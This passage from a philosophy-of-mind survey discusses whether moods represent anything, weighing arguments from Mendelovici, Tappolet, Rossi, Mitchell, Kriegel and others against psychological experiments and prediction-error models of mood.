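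A fair sample would have to include moods. But these affective qualities do not seem to be represented in undirected moods, so adding moods to the sample weakens the premise. Assuming that moods fit the pattern would assume the conclusion. Bordini thinks this then becomes a problem for emotions too. We can't learn what affective qualities are in general by settling the question for emotions first and then applying the answer to moods.

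This criticism treats the second premise as a generalization from observed cases. Mendelovici's chapter gives a different reason for it: *only* a represented property could seem to belong to a represented object in the way scariness seems to belong to a dog. That is a claim about what affective qualities must be to seem to belong to objects at all, so a biased sample is no objection to it.

But Bordini can return to the first reading and use Mendelovici's own comparison to defend it. Highlighter ink on a line of text marks the line as important. If the pen leaks onto a blank page, the same ink marks nothing as important. Likewise, an affective quality might be content when it attaches to a letter or a dog, and only a feeling when it attaches to nothing.

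Mendelovici would say that affective qualities are more like words than like ink, since "cat" means cat even when alone on a page. We do not seem able to tell from how moods feel which comparison is right, so we would need some other way to decide.

### If introspection does not decide

Defenders of Mendelovici could still reply that moods don't count against her. In an undirected mood, the quality doesn't seem to belong to any object, but perhaps it doesn't seem to belong to the experience either. That would be compatible with both views, that the quality is an unbound property and that it is a bare feel. Introspection on moods would then give no evidence for either, and it would be reasonable to use emotions as evidence instead. Mendelovici makes a similar point in a note to her chapter.

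The first of Bordini's two responses is that this misdescribes moods. If a mood's quality seems to float free and bare properties can be contents, then we should be able to tell by introspection that our moods have content, and nobody would need an indirect argument for it. The mood should also feel directed, because on his account an experience feels directed when we seem to be confronted with something other than ourselves or our experience. But undirected moods do not feel directed, and the proposal was designed to respect this. He concludes that the qualities of moods must seem to belong to the experience itself.

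This inference is too quick, because a quality can fail to seem part of my experience without seeming to be something outside it. I may have no impression either way, and few people who wake up anxious have a clear view on whether their anxiety seems to belong to their experience or to nothing at all.

His second response does not depend on how we describe moods. Suppose that oaks on the north sides of hills lose their leaves, but no one has ever seen the oaks on the south sides do so. A botanist then suggests that the southern oaks may be like a rare kind of tree that loses its leaves only once in a hundred years. The southern oaks would no longer count against the claim that all oaks lose their leaves, but they would not support it either, and the northern oaks would be no better evidence for it than before. Similarly, if moods give no evidence about whether affective qualities are always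 represented, the evidence from emotions does not become any stronger.

This seems right to me, as long as we are generalizing from cases. So the argument depends on Mendelovici's claim that only represented properties could attach to represented objects. It also depends on whether a quality that can attach to an object is still content when it isn't attached to one.

Intentionalists might appeal to the benefits of their theory instead of introspection. They could argue that if intentionalism is true of every other experience, it would be odd for moods to be the only exception. Bordini answers that moods wouldn't be the only exception, since orgasms, itches, pain and blurry vision are also hard cases, and that a theory's unity is not a reply to counterexamples. Intentionalists could also argue that their theory would make a scientific explanation of consciousness possible. But it would do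 so only if it were true of every experience, so we can't use the prospect of such an explanation as evidence that the theory is true of moods.

### A later version of the argument

Mendelovici (2018), in *Propositionalism without propositions, objectualism without objects*, describes her earlier argument in a way that relies less on introspection. We can learn what people represent partly from the role their mental states play in their thinking and behaviour. The irritation in a mood can combine with a representation of John to produce a state with the content that John is irritating. We would expect a representation of a property to behave this way, which suggests that the irritation already represented a property.

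She had drafted the chapter by January 2017, before Bordini's paper came out, so it isn't a reply to him. But it does change what an opponent would have to show. The question moves from whether moods seem to have content to whether the irritation a man felt before John arrived becomes part of his irritation with John. Sizer would deny that it does, because she thinks a mood is a bias that helps to produce a new state. His irritation with John would then have content that the mood lacked. If the same irritation is present before and after John arrives, Mendelovici has a better case, though her opponents could still say that it became content only when it attached to John.

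Her view also creates a problem for philosophers who wanted intentionalism to explain consciousness. If nothing ever has scariness, it is hard to see how fear could reliably vary with it, or have the function of doing so, as a tracking theory requires. Mendelovici does not need a tracking theory. In *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), she argues that phenomenal consciousness is the source of intentionality, and that all intentionality is phenomenal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, relatively few philosophers go that far. She can still say that how a mood feels is identical with its content, but she can't explain representation independently of consciousness and then use it to explain consciousness, as Dretske and Tye hoped to do.

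Dretske or Tye could adopt only the short paper's proposal and say that the woman's anxiety represents an ordinary property, such as danger, without attributing it to anything. A tracking theory might explain how she represents danger. But the idea of danger can also occur to the insurance analyst without making her anxious. Dretske or Tye would then have to say that the anxious woman represents danger in a different *way*, and that how she feels depends on how she represents it as well as on what she represents.

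## Experiments and mathematical models of mood, 1983 to 2022

Mendelovici and her critics mostly argued from how moods seem to the people in them. Psychologists can put people in a good or bad mood, change what they believe about its source, and see how their judgements and choices differ. Some of these experiments suggest that people find an object for a feeling after it has begun. Others support mathematical models in which mood reflects how rewards have compared with expectations, and a mood might represent that comparison.

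### Mistaking a mood for a judgement

In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) look back on two experiments they published in 1983. Schwarz had noticed that his life looked better on some days than on others, even when nothing important had changed, and they wanted to know why.

In the first experiment, students at the University of Illinois sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The experimenters told some of them that the room made people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing. The students then described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail and rated how satisfied they were with their lives in general. Describing a sad event lowered the ratings less when students could blame the room for how they felt, and more when the room was supposed to cheer them up. What they heard about the room made no difference to the ratings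 of students who had described happy events.

The sad memories were presumably just as fresh whatever the students believed about the room. So the students seem to have judged their lives partly by how they felt, not only by what they remembered.

In the famous second experiment, an interviewer who pretended to be calling from out of town phoned students on the first two sunny days of spring, or several days into a later spell of rain. Students called on the sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives. But if the interviewer first asked about the weather, the difference disappeared.

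Schwarz and Clore explain both results by saying that when people evaluate something, they implicitly ask how they feel about it, and may mistake a feeling they already had for a response to it. If this is right, the woman who wakes up anxious may take her anxiety for a reaction to the letter from the bank. Goldie thought her mood would really become more specific when it settled on the letter. On Schwarz and Clore's explanation, she might be wrong about what she is anxious about, and might correct the mistake by remembering last night's coffee.

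The weather result has not held up well. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, reports that an Australian survey with 90,000 observations found an effect of "basically zero", and that Lucas and Lawless found none among a million Americans, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. The original effect, 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, was also implausibly large. It was slightly more than the gap between people who had married in the past year and people who had been widowed.

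The Australian researchers describe their own findings differently. In *Subjective wellbeing*, Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016) say they have robust evidence that day-to-day weather affects life satisfaction. Both descriptions could be right, since a sample this large can reveal an effect too small to matter. Such an effect would be far smaller than the one reported in 1983.

Simonsohn does not think this refutes the theory, and I agree. Schwarz pointed out to him that the later surveys didn't measure mood. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, notes that studies have largely failed to find that weather affects mood. If rain hardly changes people's moods, surveys about rain can't show how people use their moods.

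Experiments that change mood in other ways have had mixed results. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes one in which people spent time in a pleasant or unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room rated their lives higher but their own housing lower, presumably because it compared badly with the room. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* found that good and bad moods had little or no effect on how people described their jobs, health and personalities, at least when the questions were neutrally worded. People may consult their mood when a question is vague, such as how their life is going, and ignore it when they have more definite information.

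### Laughing at a horse

Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce a feeling that has even less to do with the person's situation. In 1998 Itzhak Fried and colleagues described a 16-year-old girl whose brain they were mapping because of her epilepsy. When they stimulated a small area of her left frontal lobe, she smiled, and at higher currents she laughed. She also felt amused, and each time she gave a reason. Once she said that the horse in a picture she was naming was funny, and another time she said that the people standing around her were funny.

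Her amusement may have been about nothing, and she may have invented an object for it. Or the current may have made the horse look funny to her, in which case her amusement was about the horse even though the current caused it. Mendelovici could add a third account, in which the girl first represented funniness without attributing it to anything, and then attributed it to the horse. The girl's remarks fit all three accounts. But they are a reason not to rely on Searle's question, because she could say at once what she was laughing at even though she laughed at whatever happened to be there.

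A year later, Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues reported on a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no psychiatric history. When they stimulated one site deep in her brain, she soon began to cry, and said that she no longer wanted to live and that everything was useless. The depression lifted within about 90 seconds after they switched off the current.

Unlike the girl, who picked out something in the room, she spoke about herself and her life as a whole, as Solomon or Crane would expect of a depressed person. However, someone who suddenly feels dreadful and sees nothing nearby to explain it may well reach for a more general reason. Each report also concerns a single patient.

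### Shargel's test for having an object

Since we may be wrong about what our feelings are about, Shargel (2015), in *Emotions without objects*, proposes a test that doesn't rely on what people say. A state has a particular object only if it influences thought and behaviour in ways that are specific to that object. It isn't enough for the object to have caused the state. For example, your belief that there is a pen on the desk plays a special part in what you do about pens. If it affected your dealings with pens and pencils in exactly the same way, nobody would have grounds for saying it was about a pen.

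Shargel argues that emotions fail this test as well as moods, though most philosophers would expect only moods to fail it. His main evidence is a 2000 experiment by David DeSteno and colleagues, in which people described events that had made them angry, sad or happy. They then estimated how common unrelated events were, such as how many of 20,000 drivers on American highways that day would have another driver cut sharply in front of them.

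Among people who dislike mental effort, anger raised estimates of offences and sadness raised estimates of losses. People who enjoy mental effort gave estimates that were too low. DeSteno and colleagues concluded that emotions automatically affect every judgement of the relevant kind, and that people then try to correct for this when they think the emotion is irrelevant to the question. Those who enjoy mental effort corrected too much, which is hard to explain if the emotion had never affected their judgement.

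For Shargel, the emotion itself is therefore as indiscriminate as a mood, and only the correction makes it seem to have a target. He argues that a man who is afraid of a spider runs away from it because fear strengthens his general desire to avoid harm, which combines with his beliefs about the spider to make him run. Similarly, hunger strengthens only the desire to eat, even when we say we are hungry for ice cream, and the desire for ice cream can outlast the hunger.

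The experiment supports the claim that emotions have widespread effects, but it could not have shown that they have no specific effects. Participants made estimates about strangers and did not have to deal with the person who had angered them, so the experiment would not have detected any special effect on how they would treat that person. Shargel admits he can't prove that such effects don't exist. He argues that a general emotional process and a correction explain everything, so we needn't add a third process aimed at a particular object.

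I doubt they explain everything. If Annie is angry with Bill for phoning her at home, an apology from Bill may end her anger, while an equally sincere apology from a stranger won't. Shargel could reply that only Bill's apology changes the thoughts that keep setting off her anger. But then he has to include Bill in the explanation of how her anger starts, what she does about it and how it ends, so it seems natural to say that she is angry with Bill.

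The test is more useful for moods. The woman's anxiety has no particular object by this standard, because it affects her response to the letter, the radio news and her sister's call alike. Shargel leaves open whether such a state is directed at a general feature of the world, such as danger, or at nothing. The experiment gives some support to the first view, because anger and sadness affected estimates of different kinds of event. If the woman's anxiety makes threats seem more likely but not insults, it is connected to danger in particular. Sizer could still reply that this connection doesn't make the anxiety about danger, since a smoke alarm's sensitivity setting affects only its response to smoke and isn't about smoke.

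### An equation for happiness

A second line of research began with the theory of how animals learn from rewards. In this theory, an animal expects a certain amount of reward and learns from its *prediction error*, the reward it receives minus the reward it expected. If you expect £4 and get £8, your prediction error is +£4. If you expect £10 and get £8, it is −£2, although you received the same amount.

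Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked whether prediction errors also explain how happy people feel. They scanned the brains of 26 people who made 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The equation that fitted their ratings best was:

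Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Here t is the current trial, and each sum (Σ) runs over trials j up to and including t. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. If she chose the gamble, EV is its expected value, meaning its average payout, and RPE is the reward prediction error when she saw the result. The weights w measure how much each of these matters to her, with w₀ as her baseline. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less. Its average was 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of a pound won just now (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08).

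Prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values. Winning nothing made people less happy if they could have won £2, and happier if they could have lost £2. On average, participants turned an initial £20 into £28.51, but they were no happier at the end than when they began. Rutledge and colleagues conclude that happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, not how well they are going.

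The same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues independently repeated the experiment with 50 people in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021). They also found that all three weights were positive and that prediction errors mattered more than expected values, but they could not confirm that this equation is better than its rivals. It was the best of nine for only 26% of participants, and a simpler equation with rewards but no expectations was the best for another 20%.

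It is also uncertain which prediction errors affect mood. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people choose repeatedly between two cars in a game where the chance of winning was unrelated to the size of the prize. To choose well, people needed to learn the chances of winning, but they had nothing to gain from learning about the size of the prizes. Their happiness depended on how surprising it was that they had won or lost, and not on whether the prize was larger than expected. If happiness records something, it may record surprises that are worth learning from.

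These ratings are more like a mood than like pleasure at one win, because people were asked how happy they were in general at that moment, and their answers depended on several past trials at once. Still, the ratings changed every minute or so with small wins and losses, much faster than a gloomy week passes, so one might object that they could reflect a string of brief emotions, each about the latest gamble.

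### A taxi driver's mood

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, treat mood as a running average of recent prediction errors. In its simplest form, each outcome moves the mood part of the way towards the latest error:

new mood = old mood + η × (prediction error − old mood)

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far mood moves. Expectation changes by a similar rule, moving part of the way towards the latest reward. Suppose a taxi driver expects £4 tips, starts in a neutral mood of 0, and has a learning rate of 0.5 for both mood and expectation. His next five passengers tip £8, £8, £8, £8 and £6.

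| Passenger | Tip | Expected tip | Prediction error | Mood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8 | £4.00 | +4.00 | +2.00 |
| 2 | £8 | £6.00 | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| 3 | £8 | £7.00 | +1.00 | +1.50 |
| 4 | £8 | £7.50 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| 5 | £6 | £7.75 | −1.75 | −0.38 |

For the last row, the calculation is 1.00 + 0.5 × (−1.75 − 1.00) = −0.375. His mood starts to fade while the tips are still excellent, because he is getting used to them. The fifth tip puts him in a slightly bad mood, although it is 50% more than he first expected.

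Eldar and Niv asked whether mood also changes how good a reward seems. In their model, the perceived reward is the actual reward multiplied by fᵐ, where m is the person's mood on a scale from −1 to 1 and f measures the strength of the effect. If f is 1, mood makes no difference. If f is 1.2, a reward of 10 seems like 12 in the best possible mood and about 8.3 in the worst.

To test this, 56 people learned by trial and error which slot machines were most likely to pay out 25 cents. They then won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune and played a new set of machines. Winners reported feeling better and losers worse. Later, everyone chose between old and new machines that were equally likely to pay out. Among people whose answers to a questionnaire suggested unstable moods, winners preferred the machines they had played after the wheel of fortune, and losers preferred those they had played before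 it. They did not think their favourites paid out more often, so the same 25 cents had apparently seemed more valuable in a good mood.

People with stable moods showed no such preference. Among the others, the result only just reached statistical significance in each of the two groups tested, so the evidence is modest. Later studies with a wheel of fortune have had mixed results. In *A mechanistic account of serotonin’s impact on mood*, a good mood affected learning in people who were taking a common type of antidepressant. In both experiments in *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, winning or losing changed people's moods but not how well they learned which options were best.

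### What a record of surprises might be for

If moods distort our view of rewards, it is puzzling that we have them. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) suggest that the distortion is useful when rewards rise or fall together. When spring is coming, for example, all the trees will soon have more fruit. An animal that finds more fruit than expected on several trees could revise its expectations one tree at a time, but a good mood makes each new fruit seem better than it is, so the animal's expectations rise faster and catch up with the season.

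If the driver's mood adds half its value to each tip, he expects £7.50 after two passengers instead of £7, which is closer to the £8 they actually give him. After three he expects £8.25, so the fourth £8 is a slight disappointment. The mechanism that helps his expectations catch up also makes them overshoot. In Eldar and Niv's simulations, an effect of f = 1.2 was enough to make mood swing up and down indefinitely while the reward stayed at 10. They propose this as a possible model of the cycles in bipolar disorder.

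In *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage*, Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2022) replace the prediction error with the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the average value of what you would usually do in that situation. Mood is then a running total of recent advantages in which older ones gradually fade. *The pursuit of happiness* describes this as a later version of the idea that mood represents momentum. The model allows for regret, so if the driver chooses the airport over the station and then hears that the station was much busier, his mood may suffer even though his tips were better than he expected.

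### What would the average represent?

These models give tracking theories of representation, such as Dretske's, a definite candidate for the content of moods. The driver's mood varies with his recent prediction errors, so a good mood would represent something like "things are going better than expected". The average in these models is a separate quantity with its own effects, whereas nothing in the mind has to represent the average in Seager's account.

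If mood is an average of this kind, that would also explain why its content has no particular object. After the fifth passenger, the driver's mood is −0.38, but many other sequences of tips would have produced the same number, so the tips can't be worked out from it. The same loss of information would explain why the woman can't find what her anxiety is about.

The models disagree, however, about the content of mood. Suppose that half the driver's passengers tip £8 and half tip £4, and that he learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones. He will come to expect about £7, although the average tip is £6. His prediction errors will then be +£1 and −£3, and his average mood will be −1 for as long as this continues. Eldar and colleagues suggest that something like this may happen in depression. His mood is accurate if it represents things as going worse than expected, but false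 if it represents momentum, meaning that tips are getting worse, because they haven't changed. On the advantage model, his mood would concern how well his own choices are turning out compared with his usual ones.

A tracking theorist who determines content by what mood reliably varies with would probably choose the first content, while one who determines it by mood's function, as Price does, would have reason to prefer the second. We therefore can't use the equations to determine what moods represent without first deciding what makes something a representation.

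None of these contents would be enough for an intentionalist. Gloom, irritability and anxiety feel different, even though they might all go with the same negative average. DeSteno's results suggest that they also have different effects, since anger and sadness changed people's expectations about different kinds of event. Intentionalists could add further quantities, such as how uncertain or how threatening things have been, but the models discussed here have only one scale, from bad to good. The models also do little to explain waking up anxious after a good day, since nothing surprising need have happened overnight.

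### Steering without representing

A more basic objection is that a quantity can control what a system does without the system representing anything. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder illustrated this with the governor of a steam engine. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and rise as it speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. The angle of the arms varies with the engine's speed and helps to control it. Van Gelder nevertheless denied that the angle represents the speed. The arms and the engine constantly affect each other, and we can explain this without mentioning representation.

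Mood could work in the same way. Perhaps good surprises raise the level of some brain chemical, the level slowly falls, and the brain responds more strongly to rewards while it is high. Someone who measured the level could calculate how a person's day had gone, but that doesn't mean the person gets any information from it. Sizer could therefore accept the whole model and say that the level is a setting of the mind that happens to depend on past surprises.

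William Bechtel replied to van Gelder that the angle does represent the speed, because the steam valve responds to the angle, and this keeps the engine steady only because the angle varies with the speed. I find this reasonable, though it makes it fairly easy for something to count as a representation. By this test, a mood would represent recent surprises if some other process used it as a guide to them, as learning does in the example of the fruit trees.

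The evidence that learning uses mood in this way is thin so far. In the 2015 experiment, the evidence came only from people with unstable moods. Eldar and Niv also point out that their explanation of mood swings doesn't require mood itself to affect how rewards seem. A surprising win might improve someone's mood and, separately, make later rewards seem better. But Eldar and colleagues cite experiments in which looking at emotional faces, with no win or loss, changed how people responded to rewards and learned from them. This suggests that mood itself can have the effect, unless the faces changed people's responses in some other way. If mood is only a side effect, the driver's mood will still rise and fall with his tips, but he would learn what to expect from his passengers just as well without those changes in mood.

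## 2018 to 2019: moods as about likelihoods, unidentified objects or things in general

By 2018, every candidate for what moods represent had met serious objections. The whole world seemed too large, the body seemed irrelevant, and properties that belong to nothing were hard to make sense of. Over the next two years, Christine Tappolet, Mauro Rossi, Jonathan Mitchell and Uriah Kriegel each proposed an alternative. They accept that the woman in bed cannot name anything she is anxious about, but hold that her anxiety is still about something.

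### Something may well turn out to be fearsome

Tappolet takes emotions to be perceptual experiences of value. When you are afraid of a dog, it seems fearsome to you, much as it seems brown. According to passages that Grzankowski and Textor quote from her 2018 chapter, an anxious mood is also a perceptual experience, but it presents a likely possibility. The woman in bed feels that something or other may well turn out to be fearsome. When the letter from the bank arrives, that possibility seems to have come true.

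Price's similar account did not explain why the insurance analyst stays calm. Tappolet can answer that the analyst only judges a threat to be likely, whereas the woman perceives the likelihood of something fearsome. Tappolet also avoids Goldie's problem with the man who shouts that he hates people. The man's hatred is very general, but it is about how people are, not how something might turn out, so she need not call it a mood.

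Grzankowski and Textor reply with two cases. In the first, you are walking through an unfamiliar city when it strikes you that you are in a bad area for an outsider and that things could turn threatening at any moment. You look for the quickest way back to a landmark you know. You feel what Tappolet says an anxious person feels, but Grzankowski and Textor find it hard to call this a mood. They describe it as sudden panic and a belief that you are in the wrong place.

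The case is less clear than they suggest. Someone in that street might well be startled by a footstep, then by a parked car with its engine running, then by a man who only wants to know the time. The woman's anxiety spreads over her letter, her radio and her sister's call in the same way. Your fright would end when you reached the landmark, but moods can be short too. A better reason not to call it a mood is that you could immediately say that the street was worrying you. Tappolet could require that the possibility not be tied to any one place, but then her account would rely on the lack of an object as well as on the likelihood.

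In the second case, you wake in a foul mood after a bad night. You have no meetings, nobody else is at home, and you could go back to sleep. You remind yourself that nothing is wrong with the world and that you are just tired. Grzankowski and Textor think it would be a stretch to say that anything strikes you as likely to be annoying, even though you are still in a bad mood.

Perceptions can persist when we know better, so the day could still seem likely to be annoying even if you tell yourself it won't be. A reed in water still looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight. Gallegos (2017) explains in *Moods Are Not Colored Lenses* that defenders of perceptual theories say the same of a passenger who feels anxious on a plane despite knowing that it is safe. But in Grzankowski and Textor's example, you are also too tired to give the day any thought. Tappolet would have to say that the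 day still strikes you as likely to be annoying, and there is no sign of this apart from your bad mood.

Grzankowski and Textor also argue that likelihood does not make a feeling diffuse, since a chess player who senses that her queen is in danger feels a likely possibility but can easily say what it concerns. They are right about likelihood, but this example is less of a problem for Tappolet, because she also says that the threat comes from *something or other*, which is not true of the threat to the queen.

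Good moods fit Tappolet's account less well than anxiety does. Anxiety is forward-looking, so it can naturally concern a likelihood. But the elated father in Kind's example, rocking his newborn daughter, seems to feel that something wonderful has already happened, not merely that it may well happen. Nostalgia is as much a problem for Tappolet as it was for Price.

### Something is wrong, but what?

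Rossi also thinks that moods are perceptual experiences of value. He distinguishes them by their *undetermined* objects, which the person in the mood cannot identify or single out. The woman's anxiety represents something as fearsome, but she can't tell what. Rossi's account is more flexible than Tappolet's because the object need not lie in the future. He allows that an irritable mood may present something offensive as having already happened.

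He argues that earlier theories made the objects of moods too easy to recognise. If the woman were anxious about the world, or about the likelihood of a threat, she could say so when asked. He finds some support in the survey by Beedie, Terry and Lane, whose respondents described moods as having no specific object or identifiable source. But most of the public's answers in that survey were about causes, and being unable to tell what caused a mood doesn't show that it has an unidentified object.

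Grzankowski and Textor object that emotions can have unidentified objects too. Psychologists study *fear of the unknown*, in which a person lacks information about what she is afraid of, and nobody calls this a mood. Rossi has a reasonable reply to many of these cases, which is that the person has identified the object but lacks information about it. For example, a patient waiting for a test result may be terrified because she doesn't know what it will be, but she knows that she is afraid of the result.

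Kenny's example of the forgotten dangerous task is harder for Rossi, because the person cannot identify what she dreads until she remembers the task. If she is already in a state of fear, as Grzankowski and Textor believe, an unidentified object is not enough to make her state a mood. Rossi could say that the person was in a mood until she remembered and has felt an emotion since. That is not absurd, but it makes the difference between a mood and an emotion depend on what a person can recall, even if the dread feels the same before and after.

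Grzankowski and Textor also say that Rossi's account misses how moods spread. When you are in an irritable mood and one thing after another annoys you, you know what is annoying you each time. Rossi can treat these annoyances as emotions that the mood causes. He would still have to explain why it causes them, since hearing an unidentified rustle doesn't usually make us hear rustling everywhere.

Bonard (2022), in *The Rationality of Mood*, agrees that people often can't identify what their moods are about, but thinks that some moods have quite definite objects that are unavailable to consciousness. His main evidence is an experiment that Arne Öhman and Joaquim Soares published in 1994. They showed people pictures of snakes, spiders, flowers and mushrooms for 20 or 30 milliseconds, then covered each one with another image so that nobody could consciously see it. When participants had to choose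 which pictures they had been shown, they did no better than chance.

Some participants had a phobia of snakes or spiders. After being shown pictures of the animal they feared, they felt worse, more agitated and less in control than in the other trials. On nine-point scales, their average ratings were about 4 for pleasantness, 5 for arousal and 5 for control, compared with about 7, 2 and 7 in the other trials. The participants with a snake phobia could not have said that snakes were what was bothering them. Bonard thinks they were in a fearful mood that was about snakes.

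The experiment is good evidence that an unseen picture can cause a fear-like state. But a cause need not be an object, as Tappolet pointed out in commenting on Bonard's paper. Bonard answers that the feeling comes from *appraisal*, the mind's evaluation of how a situation bears on our goals and welfare. He holds that the appraisal represents the snake and that the feeling gets this content from it, much as a visual experience gets content from earlier stages of visual processing. This answer is better than pointing to the cause alone, but someone could still accept that the appraisal represents a snake and deny that the resulting mood does, as with the signal that sets off apprehension on Price's account.

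Even if Bonard is right, his account would help Brentano but not the intentionalists. He says that the object of such a mood makes no difference to how the mood feels, so the object can't explain the feeling. He also allows that some moods have no object, conscious or unconscious, such as those caused by drugs or electrical stimulation of the brain, and he regards these as malfunctions. If the coffee made the woman anxious without any appraisal, her anxiety could be one of these malfunctions.

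Bonard tries to explain why people who are merely tired get into bad moods. A tired man misspells his emails, nearly hits a pedestrian with his bicycle and forgets to buy milk. He unconsciously appraises each as a setback, and together they put him in a bad mood about how he is doing. This could plausibly explain a bad mood on the evening of a tiring day, but not why the person in Grzankowski and Textor's example wakes up in a foul mood, before anything has gone wrong.

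### One's whole situation

Mitchell (2019), in *The intentionality and intelligibility of moods*, returns to the idea that moods are about the world, but gives "the world" a more personal meaning. He argues that a mood is about a person's *total environment*. A felt attitude of favour or disfavour presents this environment in an evaluative light. Kos explains that the environment covers a person's broadest set of relations to the world, including her present values, priorities, goals and ambitions. It is open-ended, so its contents cannot be listed in full. On this account, the woman's job, family and plans together seem precarious to her, even if none of them does on its own.

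Mitchell finds support for this approach in the way moods turn into emotions. In *Affective Shifts*, a man wakes up irritated, reads in his emails about yet another administrative error, and becomes angry with the administrators. The change from irritation to anger makes sense to us in a way that a change from irritation to terror would not. Psychologists have likewise found that irritable people become angry or indignant more easily than usual, but do not become frightened or sad more easily.

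If irritability were only an unpleasant feeling, it would be hard to explain why it leads to anger rather than fear, which is just as unpleasant. Mitchell explains this by saying that an irritable mood presents things in general in a way similar to how anger presents a particular thing. The findings count against treating moods as bare unpleasant feelings, but not against Griffiths or Sizer, who could say that irritability is a change that makes anger easier to provoke, whether or not the mood represents anything.

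People's descriptions of depression also give Mitchell some support. He cites a 1969 study by Joel Davitz, in which 42% of participants said that in depression everything seems useless, absurd or meaningless. Bonard points out that other common answers in the study had a narrower focus. Half the participants mentioned a sense of being gripped by the situation, 44% felt unable to cope with it, and 42% had lost confidence in themselves. These answers fit poorly with the view that depression is about the universe, but they fit better with Mitchell's view, because his total environment includes the depressed person's relation to it.

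According to Kos, Anthony Hatzimoysis argues that representing such an object demands too much of us, because nobody can take in all her relations to the world at once. This would be a serious problem if a mood had to represent each relation separately. But Mitchell could reply that a mood presents a person's life much as we see that a room is untidy, without noticing every object in it.

Kos's own example is harder to answer. He imagines being sad because he has caught a cold, although his family is healthy and his plans are unaffected. His sadness seems an appropriate response to the cold. Yet most of his total environment is fine, and he would probably agree. If the sadness presented his whole situation as bad, it would be a gross exaggeration. Mitchell could insist that moods do exaggerate in this way, and that a cold really does make everything look worse for a day or two. Or he could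 narrow the object of the mood to something closer to the person's present circumstances.

Niikawa and Fernandez Velasco (2026) take the second course in *Atmospheres and the Intentionality of Moods*. They find both standard answers, "everything" and "nothing", inadequate, and propose that moods are directed at atmospheres. Their proposal fits someone who walks into a tense meeting and becomes tense, but it fits the woman less well, because her anxiety would presumably go with her from the bedroom to a cheerful café.

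### The anxious gardener

Gallegos had already proposed in 2017 that moods concern a person's present situation. He argued against the idea, familiar from Fish's tinted spectacles, that moods are like coloured lenses. Gallegos attributes a more cautious version of this idea to Robert Roberts, in which a mood makes some of the values we perceive in things stand out more than others, without changing which values we perceive. For example, a cheerful man who is late for work still notices that his dog has spread rubbish over the kitchen, but he focuses on how funny she looks.

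Gallegos describes hurting his back one spring day while lifting a bag of soil for his garden. He worried about the injury and the cost of treating it. Later these worries faded and left him vaguely anxious. He then deliberately tried to enjoy what he had achieved. He saw that the plants were beautiful, heard the birds and noticed how friendly the other gardeners looked. Nothing around him seemed threatening, but he felt numb to all of it. On another day, he was walking with friends in a cheerful mood when a homeless woman asked him for change. He saw that she was suffering but felt no compassion, and he gave her a few dollars mechanically.

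If a mood works like a lens, the anxious gardener should have seen something threatening, or at least been unable to keep his mind on the flowers. Gallegos calls the gardener's experience "seeing but not feeling", and argues that it is common. He cites Matthew Ratcliffe's survey of 145 people with major depression, many of whom said they felt like spectators of their own lives. He also cites surveys in which 80 to 90% of people reported at least occasional dissociation, such as feeling detached from their emotions or going through the motions. As he admits, these surveys were not about ordinary moods, so they support him only indirectly.

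A defender of the lens view could reply that Gallegos knew the garden was beautiful but did not perceive its beauty. His account of meeting the homeless woman lends this reply some support, because he says he grasped her suffering in a "merely intellectual" way. Gallegos answers that we can't just stipulate that people perceive a value only when it moves them, since that is the point in dispute. That is fair, but his description of his experience does not settle the point in his favour either.

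He suggests that a mood is a bodily way of interpreting the present situation, rather than a lens. A situation here is a fairly self-contained stretch of life, such as having lunch with an old friend or teaching a class. A mood changes our sense of what is at stake in it. The anxious gardener found the flowers beautiful but unimportant. Similarly, the woman in bed may see that her room is warm and her family is well, yet feel that only her safety matters this morning.

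This criticism weakens Fish's account more than the later ones. Tappolet never said that an anxious person must see each thing as threatening, so on her account someone can feel that something fearsome is likely while admiring the flowers. For Mitchell, the criticism raises the same question as Kos's cold, since the gardener might have agreed that his life was going well. Gallegos also leaves moods with content, because interpreting a situation means taking it to be a certain way, but he gives up the idea that this content consists of the values we perceive in the things around us.

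### Things are bad, with exceptions

Kriegel deals with exceptions more directly. His 2019 theory, as Grzankowski and Textor report it, compares the content of moods with *generic* sentences such as "dogs bark", which is true even though the basenji, an African breed, yodels. Similarly, the content of a mood is *things*, not *everything*. The woman's anxiety can therefore be a wary response to things even if she is perfectly comfortable with her pillow. If its content were that everything is dangerous, the pillow would be enough to refute it.

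Kriegel's theory improves on the claim that moods are about everything, and it explains, without relying on Seager's averages, how a gloomy person can enjoy a cup of coffee. Grzankowski and Textor reject the theory but agree that Kriegel is right about exceptions. In a silly mood we say everything seems funny, but the horrors of war do not. They think that someone who denies that moods have content can also allow for exceptions, so the exceptions do not favour Kriegel's theory over theirs.

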